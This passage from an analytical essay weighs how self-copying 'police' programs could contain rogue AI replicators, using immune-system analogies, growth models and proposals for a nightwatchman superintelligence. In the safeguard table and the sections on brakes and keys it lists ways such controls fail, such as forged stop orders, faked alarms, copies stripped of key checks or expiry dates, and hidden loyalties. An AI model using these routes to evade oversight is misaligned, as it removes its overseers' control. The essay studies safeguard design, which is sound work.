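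When the infection is over, the T cells die off. In the human volunteers, their numbers halved every two to three days. In mice, about 95 percent disappear, and the rest remain as memory cells that can respond faster next time. The body therefore keeps somewhat more T cells after each infection than it had before, but far fewer than it had at the peak.

### What these police cost the body

Attacks on healthy tissue are by far the most common failure. Abend, He and colleagues (2024), in *Estimation of prevalence of autoimmune diseases in the United States*, searched the records of six medical systems and estimated that 4.6 percent of Americans, over 15 million people, had been diagnosed with at least one autoimmune disease. They counted only patients with two diagnoses at least 30 days apart, to exclude people who were only being checked for a disease. German insurance data for 2022 gave 8.6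 percent, according to *Sex-specific and regional differences in the prevalence of diagnosed autoimmune diseases*. A British study of 22 million people found about 10 percent, according to *Evolving understanding of autoimmune mechanisms and new therapeutic strategies of autoimmune disorders*. The three counts used different lists of diseases, so the true figure is uncertain.

Immune cells can also become rogue replicators. Lymphomas are cancers of the white blood cells that include T cells and antibody-making B cells. *Global burden and trends of hematologic malignancies* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports 82,469 new cases of Hodgkin lymphoma and 553,389 of non-Hodgkin lymphoma worldwide in 2022, together about eight for every 100,000 people. These figures exclude leukemias of the same cells.

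Some of these cancers come from the process that makes the police useful. Young T and B cells cut and rejoin their own DNA to produce varied receptors, and a cut in the wrong place can start a cancer. Lou (2026), in *Leukemia as the price of immunity?*, proposes that most leukemia-driving mutations are by-products of essential bodily processes. One fact behind this hypothesis is that about 1 percent of newborns carry a gene fusion that can lead to childhood leukemia, but only about one in a hundred of them develops that leukemia. The first step toward defection is common, and later defenses stop nearly all of it. Police programs that rewrite themselves to keep up with a changing rogue would face a similar risk and need similar defenses.

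The third failure is a surge that does not end. In hemophagocytic lymphohistiocytosis (HLH), T cells and other immune cells keep activating one another, partly because the normal die-off fails, according to *Diagnosis and Management of Adult Malignancy-Associated Hemophagocytic Lymphohistiocytosis*. *Trends in Mortality Rates From Hemophagocytic Lymphohistiocytosis in the United States* (Di Palma-Grisi, Locke and colleagues, 2026) found that HLH killed about 1.3 American adults per million in 2023, twelve times the rate in 2010. Better diagnosis may explain much of the rise. In a French study of intensive care units, 57 percent of HLH patients died.

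These figures count different things (people living with a disease, new cases and deaths), but they differ enough to suggest which failures are more common. If police replicators failed in similar proportions, a majority would see many attacks on innocent members for every surge that ran out of control. Those proportions may not hold, though, because immune cells have a reason for loyalty that programs lack.

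### Why T cells are unusually loyal

A body starts as a single cell, so a T cell has almost the same genes as the cells it protects. Only eggs and sperm can found a new body, so a T cell's genes reach the next generation only if the body survives to reproduce. *Multicellularity in animals* (Howe, Rink and colleagues, 2022) describes the single-cell start and the separate reproductive cells as the usual explanation for cooperation between cells, but adds that many organisms thrive with neither.

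An experiment with the mold *Neurospora* supports the importance of kinship. *Experimental evolution reveals that high relatedness protects multicellular cooperation from cheaters* reports that cheating types spread and cooperation broke down easily when cells that were not close relatives could fuse into one organism.

Police programs that all run on one model are as alike as the T cells of one family, but that doesn't make them similar to the members they police. Running the members on the same model would not solve the problem either, because a program's loyalty depends on how its developers trained it, whereas evolution favors a cell that helps its relatives. A T cell that destroys the body also dies with it, while a police program that destroyed the majority would still have the machines to run on.

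The immune system also offers no lesson in verification, because the body never has to prove to neighbors that its T cells are only for defense. The body's limits on its immune response evolved over countless earlier bodies, and when they fail, one person falls ill while everyone else carries on. A majority with a single police force for its whole network would have no such history of trials, and no other network to fall back on if its limits failed.

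Designers could still imitate the dependence. Police that need the majority for power, parts or permission would have something to lose by destroying it.

### Eight safeguards

In the earlier model, police had to start with more than (r − s) · R1 / c units, where r and s are the growth rates of the rogue and the police, R1 is the rogue's size when the response begins, and c is the number of rogues each police unit removes per day. Each safeguard below changes part of that condition or limits how long and how far the police can grow.

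| Safeguard | Effect on containment | Could rivals verify it? | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster detection | Shortens the delay, so R1 is smaller | Partly, since they can test the alarms but may suspect the monitors of spying | The rogue hides, or false alarms exhaust the responders |
| Fixed stock of police | Sets s to zero, so the initial force must be larger | Yes for machines, hardly at all for stored programs | The rogue is larger than planners expected |
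| Habitat denial | Lowers r, and also R1 if it comes in advance | Mostly, and locks threaten few people | Owners neglect it, or the rogue rents machines legally |
| Police copies only on dedicated machines | Puts a ceiling on the number of police | They can count the machines, but not easily see what runs on them | The ceiling is too low, or a copy escapes |
| Outside source of instructions | Lets someone return s to zero at any time | Yes for the design, less so for who controls the source | Someone captures, copies or disables the source |
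| Release by several parties | Lengthens the delay, so R1 is larger | Yes, because each rival can hold a key | The parties deadlock, collude or lose contact |
| Automatic expiry | Ends removals on a set date, so the force must be somewhat larger | Only for the copies they inspect | Rogues outlast the police, or someone deletes the date |
| Inspected production limits | Cap s or the final size of the police | Yes for factories and processors, much less for software | The owner hides a plant or breaks out between inspections |

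Detection and habitat denial are the most attractive options because they reduce the need for police without giving anyone a force to misuse. But they depend heavily on people doing the work, and defenders have fixed fewer than one in ten of the software flaws that AI has recently found.

In *To defend against malicious AI*, Nouri (2025) calls for a "digital immune system" of AI models that learn what normal activity looks like and act when something departs from it. Banks already use such models to flag fraudulent payments within milliseconds, and he would add them to power grids and to the machines that make DNA. He wants the defenders tested by mock attackers and hardened against tampering. But he also wants them to respond before people know that anything is wrong, which in immune terms means acting on the first signal alone. That seems acceptable for holding a payment or pausing a DNA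 order, but much less so if the defenders respond by multiplying.

A fixed stock may be less dangerous than a small force that can surge, even though it looks more threatening on an ordinary day. In the earlier example with a 20-day delay, a fixed force of 7,100 units clears the rogue in two days, while 100 units that double daily take more than ten days and grow to about 133,000. The advantage disappears if the delay could stretch to 40 days, because a fixed force would then need millions of units from the start. A majority confident of noticing a rogue within a few weeks should probably prefer the fixed stock.

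### Putting a ceiling on the surge

The 133,000 units are more than the task requires. Police that double every day overtake the rogue's growth when they number about 33,300, and further copies only finish the work sooner. If the majority confines the police to 40,000 dedicated machines, they clear the rogue in just under 14 days instead of a little over ten, and the majority avoids a force more than three times as large. With only 30,000 machines, the police fail to clear the rogue.

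A copying budget, like the one that T cells may have, could impose a similar ceiling without confining the police to particular machines. If each unit and its descendants may double nine times, 100 units can become 51,200 and clear the rogue in just under 12 days. Eight doublings would give 25,600 units, which is too few. Someone has to choose the number of doublings before knowing how large the rogue is. If the response starts two days later, the police need a ceiling of about 130,000 units, almost four times what they would need without the delay. The budget also works only as long as nobody edits the counter, whereas a limit set by the number of machines can't be raised by editing software.

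Police confined to dedicated machines cannot remove rogues from other people's computers, so c depends on how quickly the owners act.

The same reasoning suggests that inspectors should count processors, which take months to make and install. A limit on the number of police copies would be nearly impossible to check, because a program can copy itself in moments. Rivals might also use Drexler's structured transparency to learn whether the machines were running police agents. But a limit on processors would not restrict what the owner does with the permitted ones, and forty thousand machines that can clear a large rogue might be enough to overrun a small neighbor.

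### Growth that needs outside help

Chris Phoenix and Eric Drexler's 2004 paper, *Safe exponential manufacturing*, is about a physical version of this problem. Phoenix and Drexler argued that exponential manufacturing does not require self-replicating machines, though the public had confused the two. In exponential manufacturing, a production system uses its own output to increase its capacity, which can then double repeatedly. A self-replicating machine contains everything it needs to make another like itself.

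Their factories would be unable to move, live off natural resources, or change gradually through mutation. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) said the message was that systems that do not copy themselves are a simpler and more efficient way to manufacture.

Freitas and Merkle describe a design that can multiply quickly but not on its own. Two flat surfaces face each other, and a tiny robotic arm on one builds an arm on the other. The arms then build more arms, doubling in number until the surfaces are full. They cannot make their own parts, which come from a separate process, and they need outside power and a stream of signals from a computer that coordinates every movement, so growth stops if any of these is cut off. Freitas and Merkle call the outside supply of instructions a broadcast architecture and the outside supply of parts and energy a vitamin architecture.

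A majority could build police robots with a factory that expands quickly only while it receives instructions. Police software could work similarly if it called a model on a company's servers, as OpenClaw agents usually do, and could not run a downloadable one.

This is a good defense against accidents and against police that defect. A defector can disobey its own instructions, but it can't write new ones for a factory that accepts them only from someone else. This doesn't protect against a disloyal owner, because whoever runs the source can order the factory to fill its surfaces with weapons and the police to attack. Phoenix and Drexler saw this limit. They thought weapons were a greater problem than runaway replicators, since they would be easier to build and more governments would want them, and they treated the danger as a matter of military competition and arms control. In June 2004 Drexler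 complained that hysteria over gray goo had drawn attention away from such questions.

The majority has to divide control of the source to protect against the owner. Suppose five parties each hold a key and any three can release the police. If each party has an independent 10 percent chance of being corrupt, the chance that three or more are corrupt is about 0.9 percent, compared with 41 percent if any one party could release the police alone. Requiring three keys only slightly reduces readiness. If each party has an independent 10 percent chance of being out of reach, the release fails in about 0.9 percent of emergencies, compared with 41 percent if all five keys were required.

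This scheme again assumes that the parties are independent, which is doubtful. Three of the five might be allies, or might run their key-holding agents on the same model. A party that expects the rogue to hurt its rivals more than itself also has a reason to withhold its key. Keys control only the copies that check them, so a party that secretly removed the check from a stolen copy could run police without the others' keys.

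An expiry date should allow for several doublings of the rogue, because the police then need only a slightly larger force. If the police must stop n rogue doubling times after they start work, the force needed is multiplied by 1/(1 − 2^(−n)). For a fixed force that must stop after four days, when a rogue left alone would have doubled twice, the majority needs about 4,730 units instead of 3,550. If the force may work for 20 days, the increase is only 0.1 percent. The model assumes that the police find every copy of the rogue, so a few monitors should probably remain after the expiry date. It is difficult to ensure that every copy of the police expires, since anyone who has the code can release a version without the date.

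### Brakes take time

The delay from these checks matters more the faster the rogue replicates. If three of the key-holders need three hours to agree, a rogue that doubles every two days grows by about 4 percent in that time. A rogue that doubles every 53 minutes, as in Palisade's worst-case projection, grows more than tenfold. Three hours is fast for several governments that distrust one another, so release by vote may work only against slow rogues. Vermeer had a similar doubt about hunters that wait for permission.

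Speed also makes verification harder. To outgrow a rogue that doubles every two days, police must be able to multiply a thousandfold in less than 20 days. An owner planning conquest could do the same, so monthly inspections might miss the entire build-up. If the rogue doubled every 53 minutes, the police would need to multiply that much in under nine hours, too fast for any visiting inspector to give a useful warning. The neighbors would need permanent monitors or a limit built into the hardware.

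A rogue can also exploit any brake that works on loyal police. Some tumors survive because regulatory T cells gather in them and hold back the immune attack, as Liston notes. A rogue program might similarly forge a stop order, impersonate a protected member, or flood the key-holders with false alarms until they stop answering.

The body's own surge is slow, with T cells taking more than a week to reach full strength, so it relies first on neutrophils and other general-purpose defenders that act within hours. A majority could similarly keep a small standing force that is allowed to act at once, but only in ways that are easy to reverse, such as isolating a machine or suspending an account. Copying would still require the keys. If that force only halved the growth rate of the rogue that doubles every 53 minutes, the rogue would grow about threefold during three hours of deliberation instead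 of tenfold.

The parties could also agree in advance that the police may multiply, up to a ceiling, as soon as several independent monitors report a rogue above a certain size. That removes the delay for deliberation, but the monitors' reports become the new second signal. Anyone who learned to fake them could start a surge with no rogue present, much as the drug TGN1412 set off an immune surge in six healthy people.

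## Would a single unchallengeable enforcer avoid the dilemma?

If one unchallengeable enforcer could stop every rogue, members of a restrained majority would not need police reserves of their own and would have no reason to fear one another's. But the enforcer would have more power over each of them than any neighbor ever had.

Two proposals give the enforcer's job to a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. One is for countries on Earth and the other is for colonies around other stars. Both are named after the nightwatchman state, which the philosopher Robert Nozick described as a government that only protects people and their property.

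### A treaty between rivals

In the LessWrong forum post *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, Eric Neyman imagines the United States and China racing to build superintelligence. He assumes that researchers already know how to make AI systems pursue the goals they are given, but the race could still end in war. The two governments might instead sign a treaty to build one superintelligence together and limit its job to keeping the peace. Eric Drexler and David Dalrymple had considered a very similar idea in 2022.

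The night watchman would prevent invasions and large bioterror attacks but leave ordinary crime to national governments. It would warn a country preparing an invasion that the attempt would fail. If the country went ahead anyway, the night watchman would destroy its weapons without injuring anyone.

The enforcer would also stop anyone from building a comparably powerful AI that might oppose it. To avoid freezing technology at its own level, it would keep improving itself and let others build stronger systems as it grew stronger. Neyman suggests that it might earn the resources for this by taking part in the world economy. Such an enforcer needs the capacity to expand because it has to keep growing for as long as the members do.

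### A nightwatchman on every probe

The second proposal began as a passing remark in a supplement to *AI 2040*, a scenario by the nonprofit AI Futures Project in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The nonprofit presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. The supplement, on governing space, suggests that every probe sent to settle another star could carry a nightwatchman superintelligence, which would stop the new colony from launching probes to seize others' resources.

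Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) develops the remark into a fuller plan. The nightwatchman would enforce a short code: respect property rights, don't destroy the universe, and don't create suffering on an astronomical scale. Colonies could otherwise govern themselves.

This code would still be needed under defense dominance. Defense dominance might protect each colony from conquest, but a colony could still burn whole stars to win a race for unclaimed territory, torture its own inhabitants behind its defenses, or set off vacuum decay. Jordan Stone argues in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* that if hundreds of thousands of star systems act independently, one will almost inevitably cause a galaxy-ending disaster unless a very demanding system of government prevents it.

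Within each colony, the nightwatchman would keep a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to defeat everyone else there. It would watch industrial build-up and check how the colony used its computers. Any new superintelligence would have to be aligned with the nightwatchman or too weak to interfere with it.

The earlier model of an entrenched rogue helps explain the attention to industry. Suppose the nightwatchman owns 5 percent of a colony's resources, and overcoming one unit of defense takes 100 units of force. A rogue that spends a tenth of its resources on defense becomes too strong to remove once it holds more than 0.5 percent of the colony. The nightwatchman must therefore either own much more of the colony or notice a secret factory while it is still small.

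No probe could leave the colony without its own copy of the nightwatchman, so nightwatchmen would multiply along with the colonies they policed. After 37 doublings, there would be about 137 billion colonies, each with a nightwatchman. The nightwatchman would be one of the most numerous replicators in existence, although it would copy itself only when colonists launched a probe.

A nightwatchman that leaves on the same probe as the colonists does not have to catch up with a rogue. This is an advantage over the self-copying police considered earlier, which started far behind.

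### Why help from elsewhere comes too late

The nearest star to the Sun is about 4.2 light-years away. A colony there that called Earth for help would wait about eight and a half years even if the police left as soon as the call arrived and traveled at nearly the speed of light. In that time, a rogue that doubled only once a year would grow more than 300-fold. At a tenth of the speed of light, the wait would be about 47 years, long enough for the rogue to use up everything within its reach.

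A huge surge capacity on Earth would therefore be useless to the colony. The force must already be there, or the colony must be able to produce it locally. Between galaxies, news of an attack could take millions of years to arrive. Forethought cites Kevin Kohler's observation that historical empires held together with message delays of up to about three months, the time a ship took to sail from England to Australia in the nineteenth century. A message to the nearest star would take about 17 times as long.

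Distance also makes a neighbor's reserve less threatening, at least if defense has the advantage. If an army needs decades to arrive and its target sees it coming, the target has time to prepare. The security dilemma might therefore be mild between stars but still severe within one star system, where inhabitants can reach one another in hours or days.

Police cannot easily chase escaped rogues either. A police probe moving at almost the speed of light would need about 990 years to catch a rogue probe that had left ten years earlier at 99 percent of that speed. It could also follow only one of the many directions the rogues had taken. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (Wiley, 2011) makes a similar argument about probes that mutate into predators of other probes. If the original probes spread outward in a disk, predators that start later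 and move no faster fill a smaller disk and never reach the edge of the larger one.

Forethought warns against sending settlers before nightwatchmen, because rogue colonies might outrun or overpower them. It concedes that very slow probes, or probes that cannot copy themselves, could safely leave without a nightwatchman. Nobody yet knows how capable a probe must be before it becomes dangerous.

### Would self-copying police clear out the rogues?

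The majority might instead send out police that hunt rogue probes and copy themselves from the remains. In *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, Forgan (2019) modeled such predators to see whether they could explain why nobody has seen an alien probe. His prey can stand in for rogues and his predators for police.

Let R be the number of rogue probes at a star and P the number of police, both in thousands. Rogues multiply at the rate r until they approach the largest number K that the star can support. Each thousand police add k to a rogue's risk of destruction. Police gain copies at the rate g when they meet rogues, and break down at the rate m. Then

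dR/dt = r · R · (1 − R/K) − k · P · R

and

dP/dt = g · R · P − m · P.

The police population stops growing when R = m/g, because the police then catch just enough rogues to replace their own losses. Forgan set both g and m to 1 and K to 20, with time measured in millions of years, so the rogues settle at about 1,000 per star, or 5 percent of what the star could support. The formula also implies that if the police destroyed rogues twice as fast but copied themselves no faster, just as many rogues would survive and there would be half as many police.

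Forgan ran these equations on a network of 500 stars, with both types of probe traveling between neighbors. When conditions were the same at every star, the two populations rose and fell, then settled into coexistence. When travel was very rare, this took 200 to 400 million years, but the final totals were similar. When the prey's growth rate varied from star to star, the populations kept oscillating. Large numbers of prey survived throughout, so he concluded that predators would not hide alien probes from us.

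The model may overestimate the rogues' ability to survive, because its equations allow a population to shrink to a small fraction of one probe and then recover. A real population that small would be extinct. But the more important assumption is that police can survive only by consuming rogues.

Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, considered this assumption unrealistic because a probe that could already build copies from asteroids would probably keep that ability after turning predator. They therefore gave predators a second source of growth that does not depend on prey. If this growth is enough to replace the predators' losses, the prey die out, but the predators then spread through the galaxy about as fast as the original probes would have.

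Neither result is satisfactory for a restrained majority. Police that live only on rogues never eliminate them all. If the police can live on anything, they eliminate the rogues but become the new swarm themselves.

In the same equations, a third arrangement works better: a police force of constant size. With Forgan's values for r and k, rogues decline toward zero if the majority keeps more than about 450 police at every star, even when there is nothing to hunt. Police that live on rogues settle at around 430 because they lose members as rogues become scarce. The nightwatchman resembles the constant force, since it neither shrinks nor grows when rogues are scarce. But the equations assume the constant-risk law, so in practice the nightwatchman would have to act before rogues became too numerous to handle.

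In both papers, predators first appear through copying errors. A nightwatchman that multiplied alongside billions of colonies would face the same danger, and the worst error would be one that loosened the nightwatchman's own limits. Forethought hopes that backups, error correction and mathematically verified software can prevent such errors.

### One code for every colony

In the paper, the nightwatchman must enforce the code with "100% reliability," meaning that the expected number of failures, over all colonies and all time, should be far below one. The paper's estimate is billions of galaxies, each with millions of star systems. If that means 10¹⁵ colonies, keeping the expected number of failures down to 0.01 requires each colony's lifetime risk of failure to be at most one in a hundred quadrillion. No test could confirm a risk that low, so confidence would have to come from proof.

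Identical nightwatchmen could all fail together, as could police units that share weights. Forethought suggests building several very different designs to enforce the same code, but concedes that each additional design is another chance for a flaw. Suppose every design has an independent 1 percent chance of a fatal flaw. With one design, there is a 1 percent chance of losing every colony. With ten designs, each used in a tenth of the colonies, the chance of losing them all is close to zero, but the chance that at least one design is flawed rises to 9.6 percent.

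Whether one design or ten is safer depends on physics. Ten designs are much safer if a rogue colony can ruin only itself, but one is safer if a rogue colony can destroy everything through vacuum decay. Damon Binder, whom Forethought cites, puts the chance that anyone could deliberately trigger vacuum decay at about 25 percent.

Another possibility is to have two enforcers watch each other. Neyman considers an American night watchman and a Chinese one for countries that cannot agree on a single system. But if the American system tried to stop an invasion of Taiwan, the Chinese system might try to block it. Each country would then want its own enforcer to be the stronger, which would recreate the original security dilemma with more powerful weapons.

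A permanent code is also dangerous if it is wrong. A broad code could prevent moral and social progress, while a narrow one might leave loopholes for rogues. Clark compares the nightwatchman to an eternal government. The nightwatchman's designers reply that nobody should settle the code without long reflection, even if this delays the first probes, and that their plan leaves more freedom than an AI that makes every important decision. The plan does leave more freedom than other plans for central control, but that doesn't show it would be better than a looser order with some risk of rogues.

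A reader of *A nightwatchman on every probe* proposed that society learn by experience instead of mainly by reflection. It would increase everyone's resources tenfold, see what went wrong, and repeat this several times before anyone left the solar system. This seems a sensible addition, because people could still correct an enforcer's mistakes while its colonies were close together. These trials would not reveal problems that appear only after millions of years of separation.

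Some people would consider the future worse simply because of the surveillance. The nightwatchman might have to monitor every large industrial facility in each star system. Its designers answer that it should watch closely only for the gravest harms, so minor tax evasion could go unnoticed. It could also switch itself off once the expansion of the universe had carried galaxies too far apart to affect one another. But most lives might come after that point, and the nightwatchman could no longer protect them from extreme suffering. Inhabitants who had never built their own police would also have to learn to live without it.

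One commenter on Neyman's post thought a global monopoly on force was alarmingly close to global authoritarianism. Carlsmith has a similar worry about controls on competition. The commenter preferred freedom and faster progress in defensive technology, but might accept several watchmen with separate territories and free movement between them.

Forethought says it would probably oppose its own proposal without strong guarantees that the nightwatchman would enforce only the narrow code, and it doesn't trust any present government with such power. The need for these guarantees weakens the case for a single enforcer on Earth, because the same guarantees could make ordinary reserves much less alarming. If engineers can prove that a superintelligence will never exceed its instructions, ninety-nine members could each keep a small police force with the same proof. A single enforcer would still be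 useful where one failure could destroy everyone, or where members refused to send help.

### The race to build it

Until an enforcer was in place, each member would have reason to worry about who was going to build it.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how such an enforcer could arise without anyone planning it. The first project to build AI with general human-level abilities might quickly go on to build superintelligence. It might then automate almost the whole economy, raise an army and disarm its rivals without bloodshed. By default, the project's board would decide what the AI obeyed, so the board would become a world government in practice. Countries outside the project might see this coming and steal the model, neglect safety to catch up, or bomb the data centers.

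Their fear could be stronger than the fear of an ordinary reserve, because the loser might never get a second chance. Suppose two powers each choose, in secret, whether to wait for a joint enforcer or race to build their own. A joint enforcer is worth 95 to each, sole control is worth 100, and living under the other's enforcer is worth nothing. Any race has a 10 percent chance of an accident that leaves both with nothing. If only one power races and there is no accident, it wins. If both race, each is equally likely to win. Let p be the probability that the other power waits. Waiting is worth 95p, and racing is worth

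90p + 45 · (1 − p) = 45 + 45p.

Waiting is better only if p is above 90 percent, compared with 50 percent in the earlier example of two societies choosing the size of their reserves without rogues. Sole control is worth barely more to either power than sharing, so fear of losing accounts for nearly all of the difference.

A guarantee for the loser would help. If the winner could credibly promise the loser an outcome worth 60, the threshold would fall to about 78 percent, and a promise worth 90 would lower it to about 47 percent. Forethought similarly recommends that countries outside the project receive major benefits and credible assurances that the project will respect their sovereignty. But nobody could later force a party that had become unchallengeable to keep its promise.

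The two proposals for Earth also differ on which countries to include. Forethought favors a coalition of democracies and is reluctant to give authoritarian countries much formal power. Neyman's treaty includes China from the start. A coalition of democracies might write a better code, but it would leave out the country most able to disrupt the project. A treaty with China reduces that danger, but it might require an exception for Taiwan. The signatories would also need to verify that the finished AI had been trained on the agreed rules and had no hidden loyalties. Neyman thinks they might achieve about half of the trust this ideally requires.

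The enforcer's founders could make their initial choices matter less by deciding as little as possible. Forethought recommends a temporary arrangement that members must renegotiate after a fixed number of years, like the one adopted by the founders of the satellite organization Intelsat. Neyman would have the night watchman block early claims to space, because people today cannot know what they would be giving away. He compares such claims to an imaginary treaty of 1700 in which England gave up parts of Canada in exchange for the rest of the Milky Way.

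But the treaty might have to settle some of the hardest questions at the outset. A commenter on the post pointed out that negotiations depend on what happens if they fail, and today the last resort is war. If the night watchman bans war, somebody has to decide what replaces it. Existing property rights might be enough on Earth, but they don't cover the stars, which nobody owns yet.

People who expect a division according to bargaining power also have a reason to gather power beforehand. According to *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on permanent inequality*, the supplement acknowledges that people might then spend the period of rapid AI growth competing for position instead of cooperating to reduce AI's risks. One of its suggestions is to distribute 10 percent of space resources at first, another 10 percent after a century, and another 10 percent after a millennium. This lowers the stakes of the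 first division, but an enforcer built by one party could still favor that party in every later round.

The struggle could resume whenever the code was open to change. Forethought wants nightwatchmen everywhere to accept new rules from legitimate authorities, for example after a vote of all inhabitants. If each digital citizen had a vote, a rogue replicator could take control of the enforcer by copying itself until it had a majority. In an earlier paper, the group avoids a similar danger by giving each country a fixed share of votes, however fast its population grows, but acknowledges that these shares could eventually become very disproportionate.
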